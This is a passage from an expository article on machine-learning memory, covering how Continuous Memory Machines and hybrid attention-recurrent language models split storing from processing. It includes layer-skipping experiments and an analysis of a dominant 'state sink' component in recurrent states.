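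The maze task shows the difficulty most clearly. The network received a complete 39-by-39 maze and had 50 internal steps to find a route. The original design solved 37.4 per cent of new mazes, and the design with the store solved 61.6 per cent. But the short-term part of the trained network received nothing from either memory through attention, because all of its attention went to a blank entry that contributes zero. Regan and colleagues attribute the improvement to other processing inside the added transformer.

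An experiment meant to add storage therefore added useful processing as well. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each average comes from three training runs, with standard deviations of 35 and 39 percentage points.

Continuous Memory Machines have separate parts, and the engineers can remove one to see what changes. The split comes from the design, as it does in the digit-adding network with an extra layer, and it separates long-term from short-term memory more clearly than it separates storing from processing. During sorting, the long-term store drew on both its own contents and the short-term window as the items arrived, so the transformer could reorganise the list as well as keep it.

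### Writing a memory and using it

Large language models allow a different comparison, because they use the same layers to read a prompt and to generate an answer. While a model reads, most of the prompt's tokens (words or word fragments) affect later steps only through what each layer stores about them. When the model generates an answer, the layers also have to predict the next token.

In *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five hybrid models. These combine attention layers, which keep an entry for every earlier token, with recurrent layers, which merge all the tokens into fixed-size tables. They skipped the output of one layer at a time, either for the prompt's tokens or for the generated ones. When they skipped a layer's output for the prompt's tokens, the layer still wrote its own memory.

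In all 16 layers tested in one model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, skipping the output did less damage during the prompt than during generation. In the deeper layers, it did 5.6 to 49 times as much damage during generation. Most tested layers in three of the other models followed the same pattern, but the pattern reversed in the lower half of GLM-5.3-Flash.

They also computed the deeper layers' memories of the prompt from the activity of a single earlier layer, 63 to 89 per cent of the way through the network. This changed the predicted probabilities by less than 0.1 nats per token, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Predicting the next token directly from that earlier layer changed the probabilities by 6.8 to 11.1 nats. Forming a usable memory therefore requires much less of the deep processing than making a prediction does.

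However, a model can lose much of its memory even when its average error stays small. In GLM-5.3-Flash, when the deeper layers wrote from the activity that enters layer 27, average prediction was hardly worse, but the model could copy only 269 of the 595 long identifiers that the original model copied. Moving the starting point to layer 31 raised this to 530, so exact recall depended on processing between those two points that had little effect on average prediction.

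This is some of the best evidence that storing and processing are separate quantities, because the same layers do both jobs and need very different amounts of computation for each. But the memories in the deeper layers still depended on everything that more than half of the network had already computed, so this isn't evidence of a store that works without processing.

### A large part of the state that holds little of the prompt

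Ma and colleagues also examined what the recurrent layers keep. They measured the energy of each table, the sum of its squared entries. The part with the most energy does not necessarily hold the most memory.

The running average with ρ = 0.9 shows why this can be wrong. If each input is randomly 9 or 11, the state stays close to 10, so its energy is about 100. All the information in the state about which inputs arrived is in its variations around 10, which have an average energy of only about 0.05.

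Something similar happens in the hybrid models. The values that a recurrent layer stores share a large component, which builds up along one fixed direction of the table. Ma and colleagues call this build-up the state sink and call the rest the content. Across the five models, the sinks held 69 to 99.7 per cent of the total energy. The state's main direction stayed nearly the same for unrelated prompts, and even for random tokens.

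To find out what each part does, they changed the tables of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next once, at the end of 3,584-token prompts, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next 512 tokens.

| Change to the state | Added error (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Remove the sink and keep the content | 0.073 |
| Remove the content and keep the sink | 0.067 |
| Replace the sink with its average over other prompts | 0.002 |
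| Replace the sink with one from a prompt of random tokens | 0.017 |

The model needs both parts, but it hardly matters which ordinary prompt the sink comes from. Each layer rescales what it reads from the table before passing it on. During this rescaling, the sink adds a nearly constant signal and controls how strongly the content comes through.

All four errors are small, partly because the model could rebuild its content from the tokens that followed. When Ma and colleagues removed the content after every token instead of once, the added error rose to 1.66 nats, nearly doubling the model's original error of 1.76.

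These tests separate two parts of a state more cleanly than most of the other experiments do. The split is mathematically exact, and replacing one part has a very different effect from removing it. But the same update rule carries both parts forward, and they don't correspond to storing and processing. The sink is mostly a setting the network needs to read its memory, while the content holds most of what the layer has kept from the prompt. That content is already a product of processing, because each recurrent layer writes values that the layers below it computed from the text.
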